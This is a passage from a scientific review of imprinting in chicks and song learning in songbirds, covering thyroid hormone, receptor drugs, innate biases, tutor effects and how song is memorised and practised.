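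The drug experiments are more convincing than the receptor measurements, which came from whole cerebral hemispheres and may not reflect changes in the IMM. The controls in the drug experiments could have been better, because control chicks had a needle inserted into the IMM but received no fluid. However, a side effect of the fluid would not easily explain why different drugs had opposite effects.

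How the receptors relate to T3 is less certain. Activating GABA-A receptors or blocking GABA-B receptors prevented T3 from reopening the period on day 4, and Aoki and colleagues conclude that the receptors act at a later step than the hormone. But the same drugs prevented normal imprinting on day 1, so they might prevent it on day 4 even if T3 worked by a separate route. Stronger evidence for a connection is that other drugs acting on the receptors could substitute for T3 on day 4. However, chicks given those drugs on day 1 still failed to imprint on day 4, so T3 must also cause a lasting change that the drugs do not.

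### How imprinting could end itself

According to the self-ending account, learning one object closes the period because the chick then avoids everything else and has little chance to learn another. This would explain why the period varies so much in length, since a chick that met a hen early would stop accepting alternatives sooner than one that met her late.

Computer models show that a period for imprinting can arise without an internal clock. In Bateson and Horn's network, the first object strengthens its own connections to the units that trigger approach, and those connections suppress competing ones. In O'Reilly and Johnson's network, units stay active for a while after a stimulus and inhibit their neighbours. Once this network has learned one object well enough, it no longer learns new ones readily. Long exposure to a second object can partly reverse the network's preference, but it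 still recognises the first, much as chicks do.

If this were the whole explanation, a chick with nothing to imprint on should stay ready to learn. The period can last a few extra days when no suitable object is available, which partly supports this prediction. But Yamaguchi and colleagues' dark-reared chicks failed to imprint on day 4 even though they had seen nothing. Chicks reared alone in lit cages also needed T3 to form a strong preference that day, but they are a weaker test because they may have imprinted on their cages, as Bateson's chicks did on the walls of their pens.

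The dark-reared chicks' failure is strong evidence for an internal clock, but it does not rule out all learning in four-day-old chicks. They were trained for two hours with a silent block. An older chick might still learn from a whole day with a hen that moves, calls and keeps it warm. This difference in exposure time could also explain part of the disagreement about when the period ends.

Aoki and colleagues tested only chicks that had run far enough towards the object to cross a sensor at least 500 times during training. The untreated four-day-old chicks they tested still did not develop the preference that chicks given an effective drug did, so unwillingness to approach is unlikely to explain the result. These untreated chicks approached the object but did not learn it, or at least not well enough to affect their choice.

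Chicks can also lose their willingness to approach new objects without having imprinted. They become more fearful from about the third day after hatching. Spalding's three hooded chicks fled from him when their hoods came off. They may have learned sounds under the hoods, but they had no familiar sight to compare him with. Fear could therefore keep older chicks from an encounter that might still have led to learning.

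Anaesthetics can delay the end of the period, but it is unclear which account this supports. McCabe describes chicks that received a mixture of ketamine and xylazine on the day they hatched. They could still imprint on a model jungle fowl on day 8, while chicks injected with salt water could not. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors had the same effect. The drug might have slowed the brain's development, or it might have prevented early learning that would otherwise have closed the period. The model's resemblance to a hen makes the result harder to interpret, because anaesthetics also delay the predisposition towards the fowl.

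### Learning a second object

Chicks that have already imprinted can learn a second object later. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained ten chicks on a yellow block on day 1, returned them to darkness, and trained them on a red block on day 4. These chicks came to prefer the red block to a grey one, but chicks without the earlier training did not. In a similar experiment, chicks that had first learned a red block later learned to prefer a yellow toy chick to a yellow block. Blocking T3 on day 4 did not prevent the second round of learning, and T3 in the brain remained low. The rise in T3 during the first training seems to have been enough for the later learning.

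Imprinting therefore kept the chicks able to learn, contrary to what the self-ending account might suggest. The account is still right that an imprinted chick may be unwilling to approach a new object, but the chick can learn the object if an experimenter keeps the two together for long enough. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the period may never close under natural conditions, because almost every chick imprints early and so remains able to learn. This is plausible for about the first week, but their experiments did not follow chicks for longer.

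The chicks also did not have to choose between the old object, a yellow block, and the new one, a red block. After learning the red block, they still preferred the yellow block to a grey one, so they had added a second object without forgetting the first. Earlier experiments give better evidence on whether a chick's main attachment can change.

Salzen and Meyer's chicks came to prefer a second coloured ball after long exposure to it. Later researchers also reversed chicks' preferences, but found that the first preference returned if the chicks then spent three days alone. The chicks might have forgotten both objects and fallen back on an innate liking for one of them. Bolhuis and Bateson tested this in 1990 with two very different objects, and the first preference eventually returned whichever object had come first. Chicks can also imprint on a third object after the second.

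These results show that later experience can change a chick's preference. This conflicts with the stricter view in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior* (Knudsen, 2004), which gives filial imprinting as an example of a critical period, after which normal experience cannot undo the effects of abnormal experience. But the return of the first preference shows that the change may be incomplete, which partly supports Lorenz's claim that imprinting is irreversible.

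Activity in the IMM changes along with the preference. In one experiment that McCabe reviews, chicks imprinted on an object while alone and then spent nine hours with other chicks. Afterwards they preferred the object less, and neurons in the IMM, mainly on the left side, responded to it less strongly. Responses to a new object increased on the right side. The brain region involved in learning the first object could therefore still change after the chicks had imprinted.

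### T3 and the attraction to lifelike movement

T3 also affects some of the preferences that appear without learning, most clearly the short-lived preference for an object that changes speed. In *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* (2021), Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues tested 190 dark-reared chicks with the same pair of red discs that Versace and colleagues had used, one moving at a steady speed and one changing speed. Untreated chicks preferred the speed-changing disc on day 1, with an effect size of 0.44, but on day 3 the effect size was only 0.08.

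The experimenters then injected day-old chicks with iopanoic acid, which prevents the brain from making T3. These chicks showed no preference, but chicks injected with the same solution without the drug strongly preferred the changing disc. Neither group had imprinted on anything, so T3 seems to influence this preference directly and not just by making imprinting possible.

Trying to bring the preference back on day 3 gave a more complicated result. The 14 females that received T3 preferred the changing disc, but the 15 females given an injection without T3 preferred the steady one. Untreated chicks of that age had no preference, so the injection itself had probably affected the females. Males showed a weaker pattern in the opposite direction. Lorenzi and colleagues suggest that the injection frightened the females away from the more lifelike disc, and that males are more inclined to explore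 unfamiliar things. These explanations are possible, but they came after the result. The experiment shows that the preference revived in a small group of females, where it was above chance but not especially strong (effect size 0.63).

To study biological motion, Miura and colleagues changed the amount of T3 in chicks half an hour before training them with the rotating red toy described earlier. On day 1, chicks given iopanoic acid imprinted less on the toy and had a weaker preference for dots moving like a walking chick over dots gliding in a straight line. On day 4, injecting about 1.3 micrograms of T3 greatly improved imprinting. It also raised the average preference for the walking pattern, but with only 22 chicks in this part of the experiment, the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.080).

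The experiments on day-old chicks provide reasonable evidence that the preference for biological motion depends on T3. They do not show whether T3 acts on the preference directly, because blocking the hormone also disrupted imprinting. Miura and colleagues think that T3 may act first on the brain regions for imprinting, which then influence the preference in some unknown way. Lorenzi and colleagues argue that the timing of imprinting and the preference has a common cause, because each would be less useful without the other. A chick that could learn again but had lost its attraction to living things might attach itself to almost any object it met.

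### From a box back to a hen

Together these effects suggest how imprinting on the wrong object could help a chick find the right one. If a chick first imprints on a moving box, the imprinting draws T3 into its brain. The T3 keeps it able to learn a second object and strengthens its preference for things that move like animals. When a hen walks past, the chick is more likely to approach her, and time spent near her lets it learn what she looks like.

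Miura and colleagues propose that chicks could form a lasting attachment to a hen in this way, but they tested only a toy and moving dots. There is separate evidence for most of the steps. Chicks trained on one block can learn another several days later, and the experiment with red and yellow walkers suggests that watching a rigidly moving toy first can help a chick learn an animal-like walker. Bolhuis and Trooster's experiment, in which chicks shifted their preference from a red box to a stuffed fowl, comes closest to testing the whole sequence. But the stuffed fowl did not walk, and they did not measure T3, so the shift may have depended entirely on the chicks' attraction to the fowl's head.

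It is difficult to show that T3 causes the return, because blocking T3 during training also prevents the chick from imprinting on the box. Experimenters would have to let the chick imprint first and change its T3 level afterwards, by which time the first rise in T3 may already have had its lasting effect. A chick that moved to a hen might also keep some preference for the box. In one of the later reversal experiments, the first preference returned after the chicks had been alone for three days, but a chick that has joined a hen would seldom be alone that long.

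## How young songbirds recognise which song to learn

A chick that hatches under a hen has little else nearby to mistake for its mother. A young songbird has a harder choice, because it hears every species that sings within earshot and should copy only its own. Males use song to attract mates, so a male that learned the wrong song would probably struggle to breed. Soha and Marler (2000), in *A species-specific acoustic cue for selective song learning in the white-crowned sparrow*, describe a paradox: a songbird does not develop a normal song without a tutor, yet an inexperienced one can pick out its own species from a set of recordings.

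### Birds raised without song

In the 1950s the Cambridge zoologist William Thorpe hand-reared chaffinches out of earshot of adults. A wild chaffinch's song lasts two or three seconds and consists of several distinct phrases followed by a flourish. The isolated birds' songs were about the right length and pitch but lacked clear phrases or a proper flourish. Thorpe also caught young chaffinches in autumn, after they had heard adults sing but before they sang themselves, and kept them away from adults from then on. The next spring they sang almost normally. Chaffinches therefore need to hear other chaffinches to develop the phrases and flourish, but not to get the length and pitch roughly right.

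Thorpe played recordings of other species to some of his chaffinches. They ignored nearly all of these songs but copied that of the tree pipit, whose notes sound rather like a chaffinch's. The birds apparently preferred a certain kind of sound, which another species could occasionally provide.

Peter Marler, who had worked with Thorpe, studied this question in California's white-crowned sparrows, whose males sing different dialects only a few miles apart. Males he raised without hearing song produced plain whistles with little of the detail that normally follows, and those from different dialect areas sounded much alike. White-crowned sparrows memorise song from about day 10 to day 50, according to Stanford University's *Vocal Development*. When Marler played birds of that age recordings of their own species and another, they learned the white-crowned song. Birds that heard only the other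 species grew up to sing much like isolated ones.

The last group is the most informative because these young sparrows had only the other song to learn from and learned almost nothing from it, at least when it came from a loudspeaker. If they had merely preferred their own species' song, they might have settled for the other one.

### Swamp sparrows and song sparrows

The songs of different species differ in so many ways that a young bird's response to whole songs doesn't show which features it recognises. Marler and Susan Peters tested features separately, using two related species. A swamp sparrow repeats a single syllable at a steady rate, while a song sparrow sings several different phrases in a row. Marler and Peters cut syllables out of recordings of both species and rearranged them, so that a young bird might hear swamp sparrow syllables in a song sparrow's pattern, or the reverse.

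Swamp sparrows and song sparrows are closely related, but they rely on different cues when learning songs. According to *Evidence for cumulative cultural evolution in bird song*, the young swamp sparrows copied only swamp sparrow syllables, whatever pattern the syllables came in. Song sparrows also favoured their own species' syllables, but they copied some swamp sparrow syllables if these came in a song sparrow's pattern.

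There is evidence that young songbirds can tell songs apart by ear before they sing at all, so difficulty singing a song sparrow's syllables may not fully explain why a swamp sparrow rejects them. In 1980 Robert Dooling and Margaret Searcy reported that the heart rate of inexperienced young swamp sparrows changed more in response to their own species' song than to a song sparrow's. Douglas Nelson and Marler later found that white-crowned sparrow fledglings called more in reply to recordings of their own species.

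### The instinct to learn

Marler called this combination an "instinct to learn". The bird inherits mainly a bias about which sounds to copy, and it learns the details by copying. In *Nature, nurture and the instinct to learn* (Marler, 1999), he complained that disputes over innateness had led many researchers to leave genes out of the study of development altogether.

Marler's theory centres on the song template, the internal standard a young bird compares its own singing with. In this theory, the innate part of the template filters what the bird hears, so that the bird memorises its own species' song, and provides a rough model to sing from if the bird never hears an adult. Yazaki-Sugiyama (2024), in *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong*, explains that Marler later distinguished this "preactive" template from a "latent" one, which guides singing once the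 bird has memorised a song. She also finds that researchers have defined templates vaguely and sometimes confusingly, using the word both for a memory of the tutor and for the bird's own motor pattern.

The filter could be quite simple. Every white-crowned sparrow song begins with a whistle, whatever the dialect. Soha and Marler tested whether young birds use this whistle as a cue by tutoring them with edited recordings. When the whistle came first, the birds more readily copied sounds from other species that they would otherwise have tended to ignore. A crude cue is enough to start the learning, as it is with the chick's response to face-like patterns.

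Researchers interpreting isolation experiments kept asking how much of a song's structure was innate and how much was learned. The psychologist Timothy Johnston (1988) argued that this question had caused serious conceptual problems in the study of song. One difficulty is that an isolated bird still hears itself and its brain develops in unusual quiet, so its song is not simply a normal song with the learned parts removed. The song may also understate what the bird has inherited, because some biases may appear only when there is a song to copy. Later experiments with zebra finches gave good reason to think this happens.

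### Copying the wrong species from a live tutor

Young birds will often copy another species' song from a live tutor, although Marler's sparrows would not copy one from a loudspeaker. In the 1980s Luis Baptista and Lewis Petrinovich housed young white-crowned sparrows where they could see and interact with a singing adult of another species. Some learned the song of a song sparrow, and others learned that of a strawberry finch, a small Asian bird only distantly related to them. They did so even when they could hear white-crowned sparrows elsewhere in the room.

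Young finches can learn the song of foster parents from another species. *Mechanisms of Cultural Evolution in the Songs of Wild Bird Populations* describes an early experiment by Klaus Immelmann in which zebra finches, which normally sing harsh notes rich in harmonics, accurately copied the purer tones of the strawberry finches that raised them. At Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, Jordan Moore and Sarah Woolley gave young zebra finches and long-tailed finches to Bengalese finch foster parents and kept the biological fathers across the room, within earshot. The young birds still learned to sing like their foster fathers.

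Such birds still have the bias. When young male zebra finches have equal access to tutors of both species, they learn more readily from their own, according to Hauber, Louder and Griffith (2021), in *Neurogenomic insights into the behavioral and vocal development of the zebra finch*. Females that had never heard song, and females raised by another species, also had stronger neural responses to unfamiliar zebra finch songs than to those of an unfamiliar third species. The bias seems to determine which song a bird learns when other things are equal, but a close relationship with a tutor can outweigh it. Some birds, such as mockingbirds and lyrebirds, have little bias of this kind. They routinely copy other species, and no species-specific template constrains them, according to *Evidence for Teaching in an Australian Songbird*.

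It is less clear why a live tutor is so effective. The young bird can see him as well as hear him, he responds to it, and he may sing more often than an experimenter plays a tape. His physical presence is not essential, however. Young zebra finches learn poorly from a loudspeaker they don't control, but they can learn from one that they switch on by hopping on a perch. Funk reports in *Wild Sparrows Learn Experimental Songs* that researchers taught new songs to wild Savannah sparrows on a Canadian island by playing recordings. Tapes may therefore have failed in some laboratory experiments as much because of the birds' living conditions as because of the loudspeakers.

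### Neurons that respond to silence

In 2016 Makoto Araki, Yoko Yazaki-Sugiyama and Mahesh Bandi proposed that zebra finches recognise their species partly by the silent gaps between syllables. A male repeats a short, fixed sequence of syllables called a motif. The syllables differ from male to male, but the gaps are similar across the species. Researchers at McGill University, for example, left 30 milliseconds between syllables within a motif and 100 milliseconds between motifs when they synthesised zebra finch songs.

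Araki and colleagues first had Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches. *The Song of Silence*, an account from OIST, the Japanese institute where they worked, reports that the young birds copied the shape and length of their foster fathers' syllables but separated them with gaps typical of zebra finches. Yazaki-Sugiyama called the result a Bengalese finch song with a zebra finch accent.

The team then recorded from neurons in the auditory part of the pallium while zebra finches listened to song. Some neurons responded to the form of the syllables and others to the gaps. The team tested the second group by playing syllables separated by silences of different lengths, then bursts of white noise separated in the same way. These neurons responded best when the silences were about as long as those in natural zebra finch song, and did not respond when they were much shorter or longer. They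 also did not respond to other species' songs, or to zebra finch songs with lengthened gaps. The white noise was a good control because it had only its rhythm in common with zebra finch song.

Young birds raised in isolation or by Bengalese finches had neurons tuned in the same way, so the tuning does not depend on hearing a zebra finch tutor. Experience can alter other parts of the auditory system more easily. When Moore and Woolley played Bengalese finch song, they recorded stronger neural responses in the birds that Bengalese finches had raised than in birds that had copied a tutor of their own species. In *Auditory processing in the zebra finch midbrain*, fostering reduced the difference between responses to zebra finch song and to foreign song, although an earlier experiment on the same region found no such difference in males to begin with.

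The behavioural evidence for innate gaps is more mixed than the neural evidence. Zebra finches raised by their own species can closely copy their tutor's gap lengths, so the timing is partly learned. Birds raised without a tutor sing with gaps that are too long, which suggests that an innate rhythm is not enough to produce normal timing. The neurons may help a young bird notice a suitable song without controlling the timing of its own. Nobody has yet shown that a bird without these neurons would lose its preference for zebra finch song.

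### A midbrain signal that a tutor is singing

Gap-sensitive neurons would respond to the right rhythm from a loudspeaker, so they cannot explain why live tutors are so much more effective. Tanaka, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *A mesocortical dopamine circuit enables the cultural transmission of vocal behaviour*, found a signal that could explain this. It begins in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region where some neurons release the chemical messenger dopamine. These neurons send fibres to HVC, a cluster of cells in the pallium that songbirds need to learn and produce song.

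Tanaka and colleagues separated young male zebra finches from their families at 15 to 30 days of age, before they could learn a song, and later recorded neurons in their midbrains. Of 22 neurons in four birds, 18 became more active when an adult male sang nearby. On average, the neurons did not respond to a silent male, to a female, or to recorded song, even with a female present for company. Their firing didn't follow the syllables of the song and could continue for a fraction of a second after the singing stopped, so they were probably not just responding to sound. A fluorescent sensor showed that dopamine in HVC also rose only when a live tutor sang. This rise disappeared after the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons in the periaqueductal gray.

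They next tested whether learning depends on this dopamine. Young birds, five in each treatment group, spent 90 minutes with a tutor on each of five days. Birds given dopamine blockers in HVC during the sessions did not copy the tutor, although they paid as much attention to it as the others did. Birds given the same drugs straight after the sessions copied normally. Blocking dopamine in two other regions involved in song did not prevent copying. Silencing the periaqueductal gray itself did prevent copying, but those birds failed to turn towards the tutor, so they may have learned less partly because they paid less attention.

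In one experiment, Tanaka and colleagues used a light-sensitive protein to trigger dopamine release in HVC while a loudspeaker played song. Six birds heard ten bouts of song in half an hour on each of five days, with the light on. Their adult songs resembled the recording more closely than those of six control birds that had heard it without effective stimulation (p = 0.023). Three birds given the same procedure with dopamine blocked did not copy the song. The groups were small, but the results make a strong case that dopamine matters for song learning, because blocking it prevented learning from a live bird and triggering its release allowed learning from a recording.

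Tanaka and colleagues say that the midbrain can signal the presence of a suitable song model. Their experiments support a slightly less specific claim, because they used only adult zebra finches as singing tutors. If a singing Bengalese finch also triggers dopamine release, this would help to explain why zebra finches fostered by Bengalese finches copy their foster fathers, and why a real father across the room has so little influence. The gap-sensitive neurons could bias a young bird towards the song of its own species, and the dopamine could make a live singer more influential, with both usually favouring the father. Recording from the midbrain of a fostered bird would test this directly.

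### How an abnormal song became normal

Even when a zebra finch chooses the right tutor, it does not copy him perfectly. *Zebra Finch Song Phonology and Syntactical Structure across Populations and Continents* notes that in one aviary, about 12% of the elements in the young birds' songs matched no tutor's, and that several laboratory studies found error rates of around 50%. If these errors were random, they would build up over generations until the species no longer had a recognisable song.

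In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009) tested what prevents this by starting from an abnormal song. They removed fathers from the nest a week after the chicks hatched and left the young with their mothers, which do not sing. They then kept the young males alone from day 30 to at least day 120. These 17 isolated males sang long, monotonous or stuttered syllables with an irregular rhythm. Some of them then became tutors. Each of 13 unrelated young males spent 90 days in a soundproof box with one of these tutors as his only model.

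The pupils copied nearly all of the tutor's syllables and invented none, but they altered the abnormal ones. They reproduced syllables shorter than about 230 milliseconds almost exactly and shortened longer ones. One pupil, for instance, cut a syllable from an average of 367 milliseconds to 243. Fehér and colleagues consider the range that the pupils copied accurately similar to that of normal song, in which about half of the syllables last between 67 and 180 milliseconds. Where one syllable dominated the tutor's song, pupils reduced it to between 20% and 30% of their own song, which is within the normal range.

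Four of these pupils then tutored other birds, which became tutors in turn, and this continued for two to five generations. Fehér and colleagues compared the songs with those of 52 normally raised males, using a statistical method that reduces many measurements to a single score for each aspect of song.

| Average score | Isolated males | First pupils | Later pupils | Normally raised males |
|---|---|---|---|---|
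| Quality of the sound | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.4 |
| How long a sound stays the same | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.3 |
| Rhythm | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | −2 |

On all three measures, the songs moved towards normal in the first generation and further in later ones. Fehér and colleagues conclude that song approached the normal type within three to four generations. The evidence is strongest for the first generation, because there were only eight later pupils and they differed significantly from the first pupils only in how long a sound stayed the same. On that measure and on rhythm, the later pupils had clearly not reached the normal average.

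A male in a box with one tutor has no rivals and no females listening, so the experimenters also founded a colony. They put one isolated male and three unrelated females in a soundproof chamber and let them breed for two years. Again, the song passed down from the founder became more like normal song over successive clutches. Rhythm improved most, perhaps because the young birds also picked up sounds from their siblings and from the females' calls. There was only one colony, and the founder fathered only its first clutch; one of his sons probably fathered the rest. The experiment therefore shows that the change can happen in a social group, but gives little idea of how reliably it does.

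A simple calculation shows how a small bias can have a large effect when every generation applies it. Slightly rearranged, the model that Fehér and colleagues use is:

pupil's song = *c* × tutor's song + (1 − *c*) × song favoured by the bias + random error

Here *c* is the faithfulness of copying. If *c* is 1, there is no bias, and random errors make the songs wander further and further. If *c* is below 1, each copying removes part of the difference between the tutor's song and the favoured one, so that on average:

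difference after *n* generations = original difference × *c*ⁿ

When *c* is 0.5, only a sixteenth of the difference is left after four generations. The pull also stops errors from accumulating without limit, because the further a song is from the favoured type, the more the next pupil corrects it. Songs settle into a range around that type, and males within it still differ from one another. No bird needs to inherit a complete description of normal song or hear a normal song.

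The model describes the direction of change better than its speed. Fehér and colleagues estimated *c* at 0.86 from the sound quality of pupils' and tutors' songs. At that value, 55% of the difference would remain after four generations. The averages in the table changed faster: only 41% of the difference in sound quality remained after one generation, and 25% among the later pupils. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from 13 pupils of a few tutors. The real bias is also probably uneven, since pupils left normal syllables unchanged but sharply shortened long ones. Such a bias would cause a large change at first and smaller ones later.

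The experiment also shows why an isolated bird's song is a poor measure of what it inherits. The isolated males and their pupils came from the same breeding colony, but the pupils sang more normally, even though the only song they had heard from another bird was abnormal. Hearing that song must have brought out inherited biases that did not appear in the isolated males' songs.

A population can lack normal song for much longer if the young never learn from adults. Zoos have bred regent honeyeaters from nestlings collected in 1995. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* explains that keepers housed young males together while they were learning to sing, without older males to copy. These birds sing an abnormal song that resembles juvenile warbling. Their song may have failed to recover because each group of young males copied one another's immature sounds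 instead of building on the previous generation's corrections. Regent honeyeaters may also have weaker biases than zebra finches, and nobody has distinguished between the two explanations.

### Where the biases come from

Young songbirds might change a song they are taught because they prefer to hear something else or because they find something else easier to sing. James, Davies and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these causes in *Manipulations of sensory experiences during development reveal mechanisms underlying vocal learning biases*. They started with 45 zebra finches that had learned from recordings of five syllables played equally often in all 120 possible orders. The birds still tended to put the longest syllable last and higher-pitched ones in the middle, and to alternate between higher and lower pitch. Zebra finches with ordinary tutors do the same.

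James and colleagues analysed the songs of 14 birds raised without a tutor and eight deafened at 17 to 23 days of age, before they could learn a song. Both groups varied the pitch across the motif in some of the same ways, and the deafened birds also alternated between higher and lower pitch. A deaf bird cannot compare its voice with any template, so these patterns must come partly from how its brain and vocal organs produce sound. But difficulty in singing does not so easily explain why Fehér's pupils shortened syllables, since their isolated tutors sang long ones without trouble.

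David Wheatcroft and Anna Qvarnström (2017) swapped eggs between nests of pied and collared flycatchers, two closely related European species. The nestlings still responded more to songs of their own species than to songs of the species raising them. This is stronger evidence for a genetic bias than results from nestlings taken from their parents' nests, because those nestlings may already have heard their father sing.

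Genes also contribute to differences in song within a species. David Mets and Michael Brainard (2018) tutored young Bengalese finches by computer, so that birds from different families heard the same songs, and found that the tempo of a bird's song depended strongly on its family. With live tutors, genes had less influence and the tutor had more. Even for a single feature of song, then, better teaching shifts the balance from inheritance towards learning.

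The genes responsible are harder to identify. Hongdi Wang and colleagues (2019) crossed zebra finches with owl finches and compared gene activity in the parent species and the hybrids. About a tenth of the active genes in the brain regions for song were regulated differently in the two species. In the region that controls the singing muscles, the activity of the gene for BDNF, a growth factor, varied with how the hybrids sang. Drugs that overstimulated BDNF receptors disrupted the songs of adult zebra finches. These results link gene regulation to song production, but they do not identify the genes that make a fledgling prefer its own species' song.

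## How song is memorised, practised and fixed

After choosing a tutor, a young male zebra finch memorises the tutor's song. It then begins to make quiet, rambling sounds and improves them over about two months until it has a song that it will keep for life. Inherited biases influence what it memorises, and its practice depends on comparing its own voice with the memory.

### The zebra finch timetable

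| Days after hatching | Stage | What the young male does |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 to 50 | Sensory phase | Listens to the tutor and memorises his song |
| About 30 to 40 | Subsong, or babbling | Makes soft, highly variable sounds |
| About 40 to 90 | Plastic song | Sings recognisable syllables that still vary in sound and order |
| From about 90 | Crystallised song | Repeats a fixed sequence of syllables |

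*Early Auditory Experience Modifies Neuronal Firing Properties in the Zebra Finch* (Kudo, Morohashi and Yazaki-Sugiyama, 2020) gives the dates for memorising, and *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) gives those for singing. These dates are approximate, and listening and practice overlap for several weeks. White-crowned sparrows, by contrast, memorise song in their first spring and summer and start to sing in the autumn, so they must remember the song for months before they use it.

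A young zebra finch spends a good part of its day practising its song, though nobody rewards it for doing so. Hayase, Wang and colleagues (2018) put the number of renditions at about 1,000 a day, or some 60,000 before the song is fixed, in *Vocal practice regulates singing activity–dependent genes underlying age-independent vocal learning in songbirds*.

### Learning by comparison with a memory

The usual explanation of this practice is template matching. The bird sings a syllable a little differently from last time, hears the result and compares it with the memorised song. If this version came closer than its recent attempts, the bird becomes more likely to sing that way again. If it was further off, the bird becomes less likely to. In its simplest form, the signal that guides learning is:

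signal = average error of recent attempts − error of this attempt

Suppose the tutor's syllable has a pitch of 700 hertz and the young bird usually sings it at about 600. Its recent attempts have missed by 100 hertz on average. An attempt at 620 misses by 80, so the signal is +20 and the bird's usual pitch moves up slightly. An attempt at 590 misses by 110, so the signal is −10. A few weeks later, when the bird usually sings at 650 and misses by 50, the same attempt at 620 gives a signal of −30 and counts as a mistake.

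The bird must vary its singing because it can only select among versions it has tried, though it doesn't need to know which muscles to adjust. Much of the variation comes from LMAN, a region of the pallium. LMAN receives the output of a loop through the basal ganglia, structures below the pallium that help animals learn movements. Yazaki-Sugiyama reviews experiments in which juveniles with a damaged LMAN lost this variation and copied their tutors poorly.

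### Why a bird has to hear itself

White-crowned sparrows memorise song before they sing it, so researchers could test whether the memory alone is enough to produce normal song. In the 1960s Masakazu Konishi deafened young sparrows that had heard adult song but had not begun to sing. They never developed normal song. The birds seem to have memorised the sound of the song, and needed to hear their own attempts to compare them with it. If they had stored the song as instructions for their muscles, they could have sung it without hearing.

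Konishi got a very different result with adults. White-crowned sparrows deafened after their song had crystallised kept it for as long as two years, according to Okanoya and Yamaguchi (1997). This species therefore needs hearing to develop its song, but much less to sing it afterwards. Zebra finches depend on hearing for longer, and their songs gradually deteriorate if they cannot hear themselves normally.

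Deafness may affect singing immediately, as well as preventing a bird from comparing its song with a memory. *Familial bias and auditory feedback regulation of vocal babbling patterns* (2016) reports on five zebra finches deafened within three days of starting to babble. Their syllables became shorter at once, too soon for a lack of long practice to be the cause. Some of the abnormality in a deaf bird's adult song could therefore come from this immediate effect.

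An experiment with adult zebra finches gives clearer evidence that a bird needs to hear its errors to correct them. Experimenters can shift the pitch of a syllable by playing a burst of noise whenever the bird sings it too high or too low. Once the noise stops, a hearing bird returns to its original pitch. In *Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird* (2024), ten birds that became deaf after the shift did not. Shock from the surgery, after which the birds stayed silent for about two days, probably does not explain this. Birds that were already deaf when experimenters shifted their pitch, using brief changes in lighting instead of noise, also failed to recover it.

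### Seventy-five seconds of song

Young zebra finches normally hear their fathers sing for weeks, so it is hard to tell when they memorise the song. Deshpande, Pirlepesov and Lints (2014), in *Rapid encoding of an internal model for imitative learning*, limited the birds' exposure to a single session. They raised young males with only their mothers and put each one alone in a soundproof box. On one day, the bird could pull a string attached to a plastic female to play a few seconds of song from a loudspeaker behind a plastic male. After 20 pulls, which took a little over two hours on average, it had heard about 75 seconds of song, and it never heard another bird sing.

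| Age at the session | Birds | Average similarity to the recording in adulthood |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 10 | 26.6 |
| 45 days | 12 | 30.2 |
| 60 days | 11 | 16.4 |
| No session | 10 | 17.0 |

The scores look low because this measure requires the right sounds in the right order. On a looser measure that ignores order, birds trained at 45 days averaged 53%, compared with 30% for untrained birds and 60% to 80% for birds with prolonged training. A few reached nearly 80% after the single session. In six of 17 birds, singing changed markedly on the day of the session, so the first changes don't require a night's sleep. The birds whose most structured sounds changed most that day later made the best copies.

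A short exposure is enough for some copying, but often not for a good copy. Short exposure was less effective with a longer, more complicated song. Birds that only heard this song, in groups of five or six, did not score reliably higher than untrained birds. More exposure does not always improve copying. Deshpande and colleagues cite earlier work in which birds that could hear about 40 renditions a day copied closely, while birds that heard thousands copied much less accurately.

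In a family, the early memory also affects what the bird listens to next. Liu, Landstrom and colleagues (2021) found in *A memory-driven auditory program ensures selective and precise vocal imitation in zebra finches* that young males stop what they are doing and fly to within a few centimetres of their tutor when he sings. They do this most at 46 to 52 days old, in the middle of practice. When a father and a stranger were both in the cage, the juveniles approached after 19% of the father's songs but only 0.2% of the stranger's. Those that approached more often also copied better, although birds that were learning well for other reasons might simply have been more interested. A rough first memory could lead the bird to the examples it needs to refine its copy.

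### Babbling before memorising

In *Babbling opens the sensory phase for imitative vocal learning*, Leitão and Gahr (2024) found evidence that young zebra finches babble before they memorise a song, the reverse of the order researchers had long assumed for young birds. The first babbles are quiet and rare, so a listener can easily miss them. Using all-day recordings, they found that untreated males started babbling at about 27 days old, close to the age at which they become able to learn a song.

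To separate the effect of babbling from that of age, researchers gave some males a small testosterone implant at 16 days, which made them babble from about day 20. The tutor left on day 25. As adults, the 12 early babblers had songs 61% similar to the tutor's. Eight untreated males had the same exposure but had not yet babbled when the tutor left, and their songs were 33% similar, about the same as those of testosterone-treated birds that never had a tutor (31%).

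Testosterone might have improved the birds' memory directly, so Leitão and Gahr also silenced seven treated birds as they began to babble, by puncturing an air sac that birds need to make sounds. The sac healed within about two days, and the tutor left as soon as the babbling resumed. These birds scored 37%, while nine that had a sham operation and went on babbling scored 57%. The silenced birds had the hormone, the tutor and probably the movements of babbling, but they couldn't hear their own voices.

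The groups were small, but the muting experiment is good evidence that a bird's own sounds help to start the learning. These sounds cannot be necessary for every memory of song, because female zebra finches never sing but remember their father's song. Leitão and Gahr suggest that babbling helps the brain to map sounds onto the movements that produce them, and a male may need such a map to store a song in a form he can practise from. Birds that started babbling early babbled for longer, but their singing began to resemble the tutor's at about the usual age.

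### Where the bird stores the tutor's song

Most of the dispute concerns two regions of the pallium. The caudomedial nidopallium (NCM) processes sound and lies outside the circuits that produce song. HVC is part of those circuits and is also where dopamine from the midbrain signals that a tutor is singing.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that the NCM helps birds memorise their tutor's song. Bolhuis, Gobes and colleagues (2012), in *Learning-Related Neuronal Activation in the Zebra Finch Song System Nucleus HVC*, describe earlier work in which hearing the tutor's song again activated the NCM more in adults that had copied more of that song. Damage to the region made adults worse at recognising the tutor's song but left their own singing intact. London and Clayton blocked a molecular signal in the NCM of juveniles during tutoring sessions. The birds could still tell songs apart, but they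 grew up to sing poor copies of the tutor's song.

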